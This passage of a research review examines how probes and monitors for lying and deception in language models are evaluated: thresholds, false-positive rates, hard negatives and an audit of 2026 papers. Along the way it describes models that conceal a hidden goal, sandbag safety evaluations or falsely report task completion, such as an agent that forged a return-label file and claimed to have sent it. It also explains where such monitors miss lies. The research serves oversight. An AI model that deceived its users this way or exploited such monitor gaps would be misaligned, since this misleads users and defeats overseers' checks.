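Researchers should also measure what else the intervention changes. Li and colleagues and Sadeghi and Becker compared the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary text before and after the intervention, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence is zero if the probabilities don't change and about 0.02 if, say, a choice between two words goes from 50/50 to 60/40. Sadeghi and Becker compared all their directions at the same average divergence, so that no direction could score better just because it disturbed the model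 more.

Two directions with equal effects on neutral text may still disrupt a particular task to different degrees. Researchers should therefore also test whether pushing the model's activations along the "truth" direction changes its answers to unrelated questions in the same format as the main test, such as whether a word is a noun. If it does, the push has probably changed how the model answers questions in general.

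### When a monitor can skip the causal test

A probe can be useful as a monitor even if the model doesn't use the information the probe finds. A team that only wants to flag responses for review needs tests on new data, checks for confounders and comparisons with baselines more than it needs an NIE.

A direction with a strong causal effect can still be a poor monitor. The mass-mean direction from likely text changed the model's answers but classified some datasets worse than chance. Logistic regression classified the Spanish statements accurately but barely changed the answers. Ying and colleagues also found that intervening along most of their directions for specific kinds of truth made the model more truthful, with an average change of +0.05 on their measure, but intervening along their general directions made it less truthful, at −0.07. They suggest that general directions may be enough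 for monitoring but not for changing behaviour.

A causal test is necessary when a paper claims that the probe reveals what the model believes, or when someone plans to steer the model with the direction. It may also help predict whether a monitor will still work after further training. If the model relies on the information, losing it would probably make the model worse at its task, whereas training could remove or rearrange unused information with little effect on performance. The monitor could still fail, so the team would have to test it again on the new model.

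## Setting a threshold and reporting false positives

A monitor must either flag a response or not, so it needs a threshold, which AUROC doesn't specify. If the monitor may flag only 1% of honest responses, that threshold depends almost entirely on the few honest responses that score highest.

### Why a high AUROC can mislead

Suppose there are two probes, A and B. Probe A scores 2% of honest responses, perhaps those that contain fiction, above every lie, and the other 98% below every lie. Probe B scores half of the lies above every honest response, but its scores don't distinguish the other half from honest responses.

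| Probe | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0% | 100% |
| B | 0.75 | 50.5% | 52.5% |

If the user can tolerate false alarms on at most 1% of honest responses, Probe A is useless and Probe B catches half of the lies.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. It steers only when the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. With free users it behaves like the original model, and it denies the goal to them too. On denials to free users, the probe had an AUROC of 0.75, but at a 2% FPR it flagged only 2% of them, no more than random flagging would. The AUROC alone would therefore have given a wrong idea of how many denials the monitor would flag. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users, in which case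 it was correct not to flag those denials.

### Choosing the threshold and testing it

A sound procedure uses two separate sets of honest data:

1. Collect honest responses of the kinds the monitor will meet. Keep them out of the probe's training and out of the choice of layer.
2. Decide what can raise an alarm (a token, a response, one step of an agent's work or a whole run) and score the honest data in the same way.
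3. For a 1% FPR, put the threshold at the 99th percentile, the score that only 1% of the honest examples exceed.
4. Freeze the threshold, run the probe on fresh honest data, preferably from another source, and report the share it flags.
5. Run the probe on lies with the same threshold to measure recall.

Papers that stop at the third step report an FPR of 1% only because they chose the threshold to produce that rate. If they set it on 100 honest responses, the threshold depends on a single response. Even with 1,000 fresh honest responses, an estimate of a true 1% rate has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. If $n$ fresh honest responses produce no false alarms, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about $3/n$, so supporting a claim of less than 1% takes about 300 responses without a false alarm.

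Even on ordinary text, a threshold can produce a different false positive rate (FPR) from the one it was set for. *NormDetect* (2026), a study of detectors for machine-written web pages, tested an existing detector on 7,521 human-written documents not used to set its threshold. The detector flagged 21 of them, 2.8 times the intended rate. The researchers then adjusted their own detector's threshold until it also flagged 21, and the two had almost the same recall, 61.2% for the new detector and 60.3% for the existing one. Recall figures are comparable only at the same measured FPR, which may differ from the intended FPR.

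In their tests on AI agents, Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores for honest steps in the same test. They did this for both probes and text monitors, so the comparison is fair. But a user would have to set the threshold before seeing those steps, and the results don't show whether it would still flag only about 1% of honest steps on other tasks. The researchers warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic deployments.

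### The 96% result and its correction

The best-known result at a low FPR comes from the 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They trained their main probe on simple facts, each presented as the model's reply to two prompts. One prompt began "Pretend you are an honest person", and the other asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They left out the last five tokens of each fact, so the text used for training might end at "The blue whale is the", before the statement had become true or false.

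A probe trained on incomplete statements of fact was tested on much richer scenarios, in which a model conceals insider trading, deliberately does badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging) or plays a character with a reason to lie. Natarajan and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading and sandbagging. According to Cooney and colleagues, the reported recall was at least 96% with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on ordinary chat. The probe appeared to have learned to detect strategic deception with few false alarms.

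When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could match the reported performance only by setting the threshold as the released code does, which appears to differ from the method in the original paper. The paper describes averaging the token scores within each response and setting the threshold so that 1% of honest responses exceed it. The code pooled the token scores from all honest responses and set the threshold at the 99th percentile. With the threshold set as the paper describes, recall on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

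An invented set of 100 honest responses shows how the two thresholds can differ:

| Honest responses | Tokens in each | Token scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 long ones | 100 | Half 0, half 2 | 1 |
| 1 short one | 10 | All 4 | 4 |
| 1 short one | 10 | All 5 | 5 |
| 1 short one | 10 | All 6 | 6 |

The pool has 9,730 tokens, so the top 1% is about 97 tokens. Only 30 of those come from the short responses, so the 99th percentile falls among the tokens that score 2. With a threshold of 2, the monitor flags all three short responses, and its real FPR is 3%. The threshold has to be 5 to flag just one response in 100. Suppose four lies have average scores of 3, 4, 6 and 8. The pooled threshold of 2 catches all four, while the correct threshold of 5 catches two.

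Pooling can also set the threshold too high, because averages normally vary less than single tokens do. If all 100 responses were long, with averages close to 1, the pooled threshold would still be 2, but the correct one would be only slightly above 1. Correcting it would then raise recall. Since recall fell in the replication, the pooled threshold must have been too low. Cooney and colleagues don't explain why. Short honest responses with high scores would have this effect, and so would a few extreme tokens that pull up the average of an otherwise ordinary response.

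Von Klinski and colleagues say that one wouldn't expect such a detail to matter much. They also say Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the threshold was unstable, with small changes such as a different layer causing large changes in recall. The correction changes only the threshold, so the AUROCs stay the same. Even 73.2% may be slightly too high, because it is a result on role-play data and, according to von Klinski and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose the layer by its performance on role-play data.

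Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. Cooney and colleagues thank one of them, Bilal Chughtai, for discussions and feedback, but this doesn't mean he accepts the correction. Seven months earlier, Chughtai had co-written the paper by Smith and colleagues, which questions whether role-play is evidence of deception. Its doubts extend to the original study's scenarios. If those doubts are right, some of the "lies" that the corrected probe misses may not be deception.

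### Recall at 1%, 2% and 5%

*AgentDecept*, published in October 2026, reports recall at three thresholds, which makes the instability easy to see. Its agents carry out everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, that put them under pressure. A judge model checks their reports against the record of what they did. The probes are meant to detect three kinds of deception: false claims, concealment and evasive wording. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of runs.

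| Target | Deceptive runs | AUROC | Caught at 1% FPR | Caught at 2% FPR | Caught at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 37 | 0.979 | 7 (18.9%) | 21 (56.8%) | 37 (100%) |
| Any of the three kinds | 39 | 0.943 | 7 (17.9%) | 14 (35.9%) | 29 (74.4%) |

Of the 37 runs with false claims, 14 score between the 1% and 2% thresholds, so the slight shift from the 1% threshold to the 2% threshold triples the recall, from 7 runs to 21. The sample is also small enough that 7 out of 37 is compatible with a true recall of anywhere from about 9% to 34%.

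The two rates also use different units, since recall is the share of deceptive runs that the probe catches and the FPR is the share of neutral turns that it flags. Runs average 16 turns, and the probe scores each run by its highest-scoring token. If every honest turn had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 15% of 16-turn honest runs would contain at least one.

If the AUROC compares whole runs, the false positive rate on this test was probably much lower. At the 1% threshold, the probe misses 30 of the 37 deceptive runs, and any honest run above the threshold scores higher than all 30. With an AUROC of 0.979, at most 2.6% of the honest runs can be above the threshold. Readers would not need this calculation if the paper had reported the FPR per run.

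The probes also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts written by Gemini. Their scores therefore depend on what GLM-4.7-Flash extracts from the text, and a probe on Gemini's own activations might do better or worse.

### How many flags are right

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is a lie and that the probe flags 1% of honest responses. Among 100,000 responses there are 100 lies and 99,900 honest responses, of which the probe wrongly flags 999. With a recall of 96% it also flags 96 lies, so 96 of its 1,095 flags are right, or about 9%. With a recall of 73.2%, about 73 of 1,072 are right, or 7%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of responses that are lies, the share of flags that are right is

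$$\frac{\text{TPR} \cdot \pi}{\text{TPR} \cdot \pi + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \pi)}$$

| Lies per 1,000 responses | FPR | Flags that are right, at 96% recall | Flags that are right, at 73.2% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 7% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 49% | 42% |
| 10 | 1% | 49% | 43% |

Correcting the recall figure barely changes the share of flags that are right. It mainly raises the number of missed lies, from 4 to about 27 in every 100. The FPR matters far more to whoever reviews the flags. The estimate that 9% of flags are right also assumes that the FPR was 1% when recall was 96%, which the pooled threshold makes doubtful. If the true FPR was 3%, as in the invented example, only 3% of the flags would be right.

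The share of lies differs greatly between models. Among the runs the judge could decide under the pressures in *AgentDecept*, it found deception in about 25% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none of the 472 by Claude Opus 5. If a probe had 73.2% recall and a 1% FPR per run, about 96% of its flags would be correct for Gemini and none would be correct for Claude. The share of correct flags on a benchmark where half of the examples are lies does not show what the share would be for either model.

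A probe can still be useful as a first filter even if few of its flags are correct. If a second check keeps 90% of the real lies and dismisses 95% of the false alarms, the 1,072 flags shrink to about 116, of which 66 are real lies. A second check that also mistakes fiction for lying would dismiss far fewer of the false alarms.

### The honest data behind the 1%

"1% FPR" can refer to quite different data and units:

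| Study | Honest data used for the threshold | What the FPR counts |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, as described | Ordinary chat | Responses |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, released code | Ordinary chat | Tokens |
| Cooney and colleagues | Answers to Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions | Responses |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, agent tests | Honest steps in the test itself | Steps |
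| Hollinsworth and colleagues, hidden goals | The same model's honest denials | Responses |
| *AgentDecept* | Neutral turns in agent runs | Turns |

Everyday instructions are a reasonable place to start when setting a threshold because most traffic looks like them. But a request for a recipe gives a model little reason to write anything that resembles a lie, so a threshold set on such requests may be so low that it flags honest answers to awkward questions.

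Cooney and colleagues set all their trained detectors to flag 1% of Alpaca answers and then reported balanced accuracy (BA) on other data. A reader can work backwards from this to see how well the threshold carried over:

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = 2 \cdot \text{BA} - 1$$

For Llama 3.3 70B, the rebuilt Goldowsky-Dill probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.84 on prompted lies, meaning it flagged lies 68 percentage points more often than honest answers. On models trained to lie, the median balanced accuracy was 0.52, a gap of only 4 points. A monitor with a gap that small could be flagging nearly everything or nearly nothing, and balanced accuracy doesn't show which. These cause very different problems for the people handling the alarms, so papers should report the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers flagged separately.

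Natarajan and colleagues use Alpaca differently. When they plot probe scores, they subtract each probe's median Alpaca score so that all the probes share a common zero. The median is the score of a typical honest answer, but false alarms come from the top 1% of scores, so two probes with the same median can have very different numbers of false alarms.

### Honest responses that set off alarms

Researchers therefore also need hard negatives, which are honest responses that a flawed probe is likely to flag.

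| Hard negative | Example | What a flag may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | A short story that the user asked for | The probe responds to invention |
| Truth told in a role | A company spokesperson who admits a fault | The probe responds to breaking character |
| Honest mistake | A wrong answer that the model gives every time under a neutral prompt | The probe responds to error or doubt |
| Honest talk about deception | An accurate summary of a fraud trial | The probe responds to the topic |
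| Reported failure | An agent that admits it couldn't finish the task | The probe responds to bad news |

Fiction is the best-documented source of false positives. Natarajan and colleagues' standard probe, which follows the Goldowsky-Dill design, flagged many harmless examples in which the model was writing fiction. They also cite earlier evidence that probes of this family mostly separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. This is plausible because every reply in the training data is a simple fact.

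Their role-play example is more worrying because the standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. The system prompt made the model a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, and a probe trained on prompts about overt lies correctly did not flag the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The same kind of probe scored below chance in the shared-persona test by von Klinski and colleagues, which supports this explanation. Moving the threshold can't fix a probe that tends to rank truthful answers as more deceptive than lies.

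False statements that a model makes while playing a role are harder to classify because researchers disagree about whether they are lies. The same flag can therefore count as a success in one paper and a false alarm in another. Honest mistakes raise a similar problem, since a lie probe should not flag them, but a team that wants to protect users from wrong answers would want them flagged.

*AgentDecept* has good examples of reported failure, because its judge doesn't count an admitted failure as deception. In one task, an agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own "return label" file under the original filename, sent it, and reported that it had forwarded the printable label. A useful probe has to flag the second report but not the first, even though the attachment was unreadable in both runs.

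Researchers should report a separate FPR for each kind of hard negative, such as fiction, because an average hides a high rate on any one kind. Suppose a probe flags 1% of ordinary responses, the rate the researcher set, and half of all fiction. If fiction makes up 2% of the traffic, the overall FPR is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 2%, which is double the intended rate. If fiction makes up 10%, the overall FPR is 5.9%. Adding fiction to the honest data before setting the threshold would lower the FPR, but the higher threshold would miss more lies.

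Probes for specific kinds of deception may be a better remedy, as the Boeing example suggests. Natarajan and colleagues say that well-matched probes substantially reduce the burden of false positives. Their evidence is the higher AUROC on one part of MASK, but AUROC isn't a false-positive rate. To support the claim, they would need to set a threshold for each probe and count how often it flags fiction, truthful role-play and ordinary chat.

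## How consistently papers since 2024 run the checks

Natarajan and colleagues published their claim about false positives at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, supported only by AUROCs. There seems to be no published audit of truth-probe papers, so it is hard to say how typical this is. The closest is *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), which examines ten interpretability papers, some of them on probing. One person coded all ten, and they were chosen deliberately rather than at random, so the results don't estimate how common each practice is.

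### Thirteen papers from 2026

The counts below all come from one reading of a convenience sample of 13 papers from 2026 that train or test probes for truth, lies or deception. Eight of the papers propose a probe or use one to support another claim. For example, *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) looks for an internal sign of lying, and *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses truth probes to test a general theory of how neural networks represent features. The other five mainly evaluate existing methods or models.

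| Check | What counts as "yes" | Yes | Partly | No | Not applicable | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Checked labels, and evidence that the model knows the answers | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choices | Settings chosen without test scores, or results given for every option | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Held-out data | Test data of a different kind from the training data | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
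| Logic | Separate results for negated or compound statements | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Confounders | Data in which truth or lying comes apart from a likely correlate | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baselines | A method that needs no probe, such as asking the model | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Causal test | An intervention on the model, whatever the result | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| False positives | The share of honest examples flagged at a stated threshold | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

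"Open" means undecided. The researchers may have run the check, whether or not they reported it, so the "yes" counts are minimums. In the table of individual papers, a dash marks an open entry and "n/a" marks a check that doesn't apply.

| Paper | Labels | Choices | Held-out data | Logic | Confounders | Baselines | Causal test | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Propose or use a probe** | | | | | | | | |
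| Ying and colleagues | Partly | Partly | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Partly | Partly | Yes | – | Partly | No | No | No |
| Poulis and colleagues | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | n/a |
| Nyoma | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* | Partly | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
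| Walker and colleagues | Partly | – | Yes | – | No | – | – | n/a |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| **Evaluate existing methods or models** | | | | | | | | |
| Cooney and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | Yes | – | Partly |
| Jayabahu | Yes | Yes | Yes | n/a | Yes | – | No | n/a |
| von Klinski and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
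| *AgentDecept* | Partly | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Goyal and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | Yes | – | – |

Papers now normally test on a held-out distribution, and nearly all make some attempt to control for confounders. Four of the five evaluation papers clearly pass the check on labels, compared with two of the other eight papers. This is unsurprising, since several of the evaluation papers set out to find faults in earlier tests.

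But a "yes" covers tests of very different difficulty. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on lies that a prompt asked for and tested them on three other kinds of lie from Liars' Bench. In the first, the model denies knowing an answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose. In the second, it picks a different multiple-choice option under similar pressure. In the third, it contradicts its established description of itself. Nyoma gets the same "yes" for changing the subject of the questions but not the prompt.

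### A perfect score on a dozen facts per subject

*Rift*, posted in June 2026, shows how a paper can run several of the checks and still leave its main probe result in doubt. Nyoma wanted to tell a model that lies from one that is merely wrong. The idea is that a model that says something false while knowing the truth is in conflict with itself, and that this makes its activations more varied. Nyoma measures the variety with "residual rank", computed from the activations of all the tokens in a text at one layer and then averaged over the layers:

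$$RR = 1 - \frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_8}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots}$$

The singular values $\sigma$, ordered from largest to smallest, measure how far the activations extend along each of their main directions. Residual rank is high if eight of these directions leave out much of the activations' variation.

To control for wrongness, Nyoma fine-tuned one GPT-2 model to answer correctly except after a trigger word, and another to give only wrong answers. On the same wrong answers, residual rank averaged 0.165 for the triggered model and 0.077 for the one that had never learned the right answers. The control is thoughtful, but only the triggered model's prompts contain the trigger, and the trigger itself might raise residual rank. Testing a third model, trained to answer correctly with or without the trigger, would have measured that effect.

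Nyoma also trained a linear probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 12 facts each from geography, science and history. When trained on any one subject, the probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two. But every lie followed a prompt that began "Let's play a fiction game", and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that only recognised the game prompt would get the same scores, as Nyoma acknowledges in the abstract.

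Two other results in the paper make this explanation more likely. The probe trained on geography scored at least 0.965 on science at every layer, and a probe can pick up the wording of a prompt even in early layers. When Nyoma added the lie direction to the activations of honest runs, the model wrote fiction, such as "Harmony" where the answer was Mercury, as one would expect if the direction encodes the game.

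The sample is also very small. Even if a probe ranks the lie above the honest answer for all 12 facts in a subject, its true success rate could be as low as 78%, because a probe with that rate would get all 12 right about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

Nyoma also tried a second way of eliciting lies, a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one format in one model family and tested on the other format in another family had a mean AUROC of 0.821. This is better evidence, although both formats still involve instructing the model to mislead someone.

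Prompt length is another problem, because the prompts for lies were longer. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler until the lengths matched. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2, a small Llama-based model, was still 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Microsoft's Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma calls the Phi-3 result unresolved and suspects that the padding itself disturbs that model. The abstract reports the average for transfer between families, 0.933, but doesn't mention the drop for Phi-3.

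With the same padding, residual rank still separated every lie from its honest counterpart, but the control may be too easy for this measure. The filler in that test was "Note:" repeated, which raised the honest average from 0.160 to 0.179, about a quarter of the way to the lies' average of 0.238. A repeated word probably adds few new directions to the activations, so padding with ordinary varied text might close more of the gap.

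Nyoma's paper is more careful about its causal test than many. At first, steering seemed to turn honest answers into lies in all eight trials, because the correct word no longer appeared. Nyoma then read the answers, counted only plausible false ones as successes, and reported zero out of eight.

### When a score just above chance counts as transfer

Bhandari and colleagues report that their probes transfer in all six tests on new datasets. For Qwen on PopQA, the AUROC behind this claim is 0.573. They count a score as transfer if a permutation test gives $p \le 0.001$, and on a large test set that is a low bar. The PopQA set for Qwen has 5,502 examples, half in each class. If they were independent, the AUROC of a useless probe would have a standard error of

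$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_2 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{5{,}503}{12 \times 2{,}751^2}} \approx 0.008,$$

so any score above about 0.524 would pass. The test shows that 0.573 isn't luck, but not that anyone could use the probe. Bao and colleagues set the bar lower still when they counted every AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

The permutation test is also one-sided, so scores well below 0.5 appear as "not significant". In a follow-up experiment on compressed activations, some of these low scores were systematic reversals, according to the appendix. A reader can't tell from the main tables whether a probe has learned nothing or gets the answers backwards.

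PopQA has a label problem too, which Bhandari and colleagues reported themselves. Its questions are about obscure people and things with ambiguous names, so models often responded with a clarifying question about which one the user meant. The automatic matching labeled these responses as wrong. They made up 15.6% of Qwen's sampled responses and 21.7% of Llama's, compared with about 1% on the TriviaQA questions used for training.

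A smaller concern is that test data played a part in the choice of layer. The main text describes choosing the layer by its validation score, but a caption in the appendix adds that a layer was eligible only if its score on the TriviaQA test set was significant. This requirement was easy to meet, so it probably changed little, but a reader who skipped the appendix would not know about it.

Most of the probes in this study also come from a single training run, and only the main Gemma probes were trained with three seeds. In one of the six transfer tests, probes trained on the new labels scored lower than probes trained on ordinary ones (0.573 versus 0.585). A second run could easily reverse a difference of that size.

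### Claims that go beyond the test

Natarajan and colleagues label their average of 0.797 an oracle result, but a figure caption states that their synthetic experiments "confirm this ceiling is achievable" in advance. Those experiments used newly generated test sets rather than the ten that produced the 0.797 average, and the intended probe ranked in the top three on only half of the new sets. The abstract uses the weaker word "suggest", and the limitations section calls the effect uneven.

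Walker and colleagues make a more serious mistake with a confounder. They argue that "centroids" show more clearly than activations what a network does. Centroids are vectors that summarise how a part of the network would respond to small changes in its input. To test this on truth, they trained mass-mean probes on centroids and on activations at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, using Marks and Tegmark's likely and unlikely text, then tested the probes on true and false statements. The centroid probes transferred better, and they take this to confirm that centroids capture the act of "outputting a truthful statement".

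But likelihood nearly coincides with truth in some of the true/false datasets, such as the Spanish translations, so better transfer could mean only that centroids represent likelihood better. Scores on negated statements would help test this, because if the centroid probes also did better there, likelihood could not explain it.

In this case, the researchers reused the data from a confounder check but didn't apply the reasoning behind the check. The audit of interpretability papers has a category for similar cases, in which papers use a validation score in place of causal evidence.

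### Baselines, small models and familiar facts

Four of the eight papers that propose or use a probe don't compare it with any method that works without one. Natarajan and colleagues use the standard deception probe as their baseline. Bhandari and colleagues compare small neural networks with several linear probes. Their related-work section describes an obvious alternative called P(True), which has the model judge an answer and measures the probability it gives to "True". They already append "True" or "False" to each answer, so testing P(True) would have taken little extra work. Their probes' transfer scores were between 0.57 and 0.74, and P(True) might well have matched them.

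Missing baselines matter less for Poulis and colleagues, because they study where truth directions appear in a model and don't propose a detector. But they acknowledge that they didn't analyse the model's answers, so when a probe does badly on sums with three operations, readers can't tell whether the model could do those sums.

Many results come from a single model or from small models. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* covers three behaviours on one 8-billion-parameter model. Natarajan and colleagues repeated their analysis of variance on Llama 3.3 70B, but the results for the 16 specialised probes come from one layer of Gemma 2 9B.

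Results from Cooney and colleagues illustrate the risk. They compared three wordings of their probe's follow-up question, asking the model whether it had lied, been honest or been truthful. Asking about lying had the highest median balanced accuracy. It scored 0.82 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where asking about truthfulness scored 0.74, but on Qwen3.5-4B the scores were 0.82 and 0.88. Researchers who tested only Qwen3.5-4B would have recommended asking about truthfulness.

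At least six of the 13 papers reuse statements from Azaria and Mitchell or from Marks and Tegmark. This makes results easier to compare, and the statements about cities are cleaner than most researchers would produce from scratch. But errors in the labels carry over, and new methods may become tailored to the same few templates. The harm depends on how researchers use the statements. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on twelve sets of facts, eleven of them newly generated, and the choice of set explained only 2.5% of the variance in scores. Their labels come from the prompt, so the facts play little role. The choice probably matters much more for a probe that has to learn truth from the statements.

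### Admitted limitations

The researchers point out most of these weaknesses themselves. Ying and colleagues write that their interventions had modest effects and didn't reliably flip answers, and that their model-written statements may contain spurious features. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that their harder statements are also longer.

Hollinsworth and colleagues are especially specific about their training data. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong (95% interval 0.57% to 0.99%), though this estimate treats another model's judgement as correct. They also report that only 5.5% of the transcripts contain written reasoning and that almost none come from the models they probe. Users can learn from these details where the probes are most likely to fail, which they can't learn from the general call for more testing that ends many papers.

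### What changed after 2024

All 13 papers are from the same year, so they can't show a trend by themselves, but the better-known papers of 2024 and 2025 allow a rough comparison. Truth-direction papers were already testing transfer by then. In 2024, Liu and colleagues held out whole tasks, and Bürger and colleagues held out topics and tested negated and compound statements. Bao and colleagues did both kinds of test in 2025.

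Reporting results for every layer seems to be newer. Poulis and colleagues note that Marks and Tegmark, Bürger and colleagues, and Bao and colleagues analysed particular layers. Datasets of lies labelled according to the model's own beliefs, such as MASK and Liars' Bench, date from 2025. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported recall at a 1% false-positive rate, also in 2025, but few of the 2026 papers give a comparable figure.

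There is less sign of progress on baselines. Liu and colleagues compared their probes with direct questioning in 2024. Two years later, Bhandari and colleagues asked a similar question about transfer but did not make that comparison. Two papers are thin evidence of a decline, but they show that later work can omit a check even after a prominent paper has included it.

### Do deception probes need negation tests?

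None of the deception papers in the sample clearly tests its probe on negated statements. The usual test wouldn't make sense for many deception probes, because the standard probe's training labels depend on whether the prompt asks for honesty. Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth value but doesn't change its label.

Lies are often denials, such as "No, I didn't change the file." If the lies in a test set are mostly denials and the honest answers mostly aren't, a probe that detects denial will appear to detect lies. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the probe's score stays low for honest denials and rises for false admissions.

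Some researchers had good reason to leave out the original negation test, because they ran other tests that serve the same purpose for a lie detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues balanced "Yes" and "No" replies across lies and honest answers, and compared false denials of a hidden goal with true ones. Cooney and colleagues included questions to which an honest model should also reply that it doesn't know.

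*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* cites the failure on negated statements and concludes that results on new kinds of data matter more than results on familiar ones. Its deception tests include 27 scenarios in which the honest and deceptive answers are word-for-word identical and only the system prompt differs, so a probe can't use the word "not" to tell them apart. In the other deception test, the honest and deceptive answers differ, so counting the denials in each class would still be worthwhile.

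The excuse doesn't apply to probes for factual truth. Bhandari and colleagues come closest to a substitute, since their label reverses when "False" replaces "True" at the end. But they train their probes on both words, so they don't test them on a new way of expressing the opposite.

### Why some checks remain rare

At least five of the eight papers that propose or use a probe cite the early failures reported by Levinstein and Herrmann, usually the result on negation. *Rift* cites neither Levinstein and Herrmann nor Marks and Tegmark.

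The best-supported explanation for why papers run different checks is that they have different aims, which several of them state. Jayabahu studies what a probe measures and explicitly excludes whether the model uses it, so a causal test would answer a different question. Ying and colleagues define truth directions by what the activations encode and treat causal importance as a separate matter. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* prefers AUROC to accuracy because no single threshold is comparable between its two kinds of probe. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but anyone deploying one of the probes still needs a threshold.

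Computing and storage demands explain some gaps. Ying and colleagues saved activations from only every fifth layer of their 70-billion-parameter models to reduce both, and ran their causal test on an 8-billion-parameter model instead. Nyoma lists models with 70 billion parameters as future work. But these demands can't explain why a paper lacks the checks that need few resources. Negated city statements have been public since 2023, and a classifier that uses only the text needs far less computing than extracting activations.

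The lack of a shared benchmark is a weaker explanation than it was. Natarajan et al., Goyal et al. and Cooney et al. all used material from Liars' Bench, but their results are still hard to compare because they chose different parts of it and different measures. Faults in a shared benchmark can also affect every paper that uses it. In an audit of samples from Harm Pressure Choice, one of the three kinds of lie that Goyal et al. held out, about a third of the lie labels were disputed. A low score on that part may therefore result as much from errors in the labels as from weaknesses in the probe.

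Conferences and journals also seem to have no formal rule requiring truth-probe papers to include any of these checks. Reviewers accepted the ICML paper by Natarajan and colleagues without a measured false-positive rate, which is consistent with this explanation. No venue appears to have tried such a rule, so it is unknown whether one would help.

### Checklists proposed in 2026

Several papers from 2026 recommend ways of reporting or testing, but each list addresses only part of the problem.

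| Source | Intended for | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Jayabahu | Probes trained where the model should be truthful | Deception rates split by the true answer |
| *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* | Causal claims about the inside of a model | The assumptions that would justify the claim |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Organisations that deploy deception probes | A defined threat, a matching probe, tests on matching scenarios, and possibly several probes together |

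Jayabahu's recommendation to split the deception rate by the true bit prevents a misreading. In the secret-bit game, the two models that gave rivals a constant answer had overall deception rates of 46.5% and 53.5%, as if they had chosen to lie about half the time. The split rates are nearly 0% for one value of the bit and nearly 100% for the other, which shows that the answer was constant.

The audit of causal claims sorts abstracts by whether they make an explicit causal claim with a stated basis, make one without a basis, only imply one, or report an association. Sorting papers on truth probes this way would catch those that go from "the activations predict truth" to "the model knows", a common overstatement. It would not detect a badly chosen threshold or wrong labels.

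A fourth proposal concerns the honesty tests that often provide the labels for lie detectors. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) studies a text game in which GLM-5.2 can declare a task complete. A real success ends the game before the model can declare anything, so every declaration is false. The paper recommends four checks before anyone treats such declarations as evidence about the model.

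One check is whether the model could have given a weaker, honest verdict, such as "incomplete". If it couldn't, the researcher should add that option and measure how many false claims it replaces. Another check is to tell the model the hidden criterion for success. If the false claims then disappear, the model made them because it didn't know the criterion, and they aren't evidence of dishonesty.

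Both checks would suit the labels for lie probes. For example, a multiple-choice test without an "I don't know" option forces an unsure model to pick an answer, and the test may then label a wrong guess as a lie. Adding the option and rerunning the test would show how many of the supposed lies were guesses.
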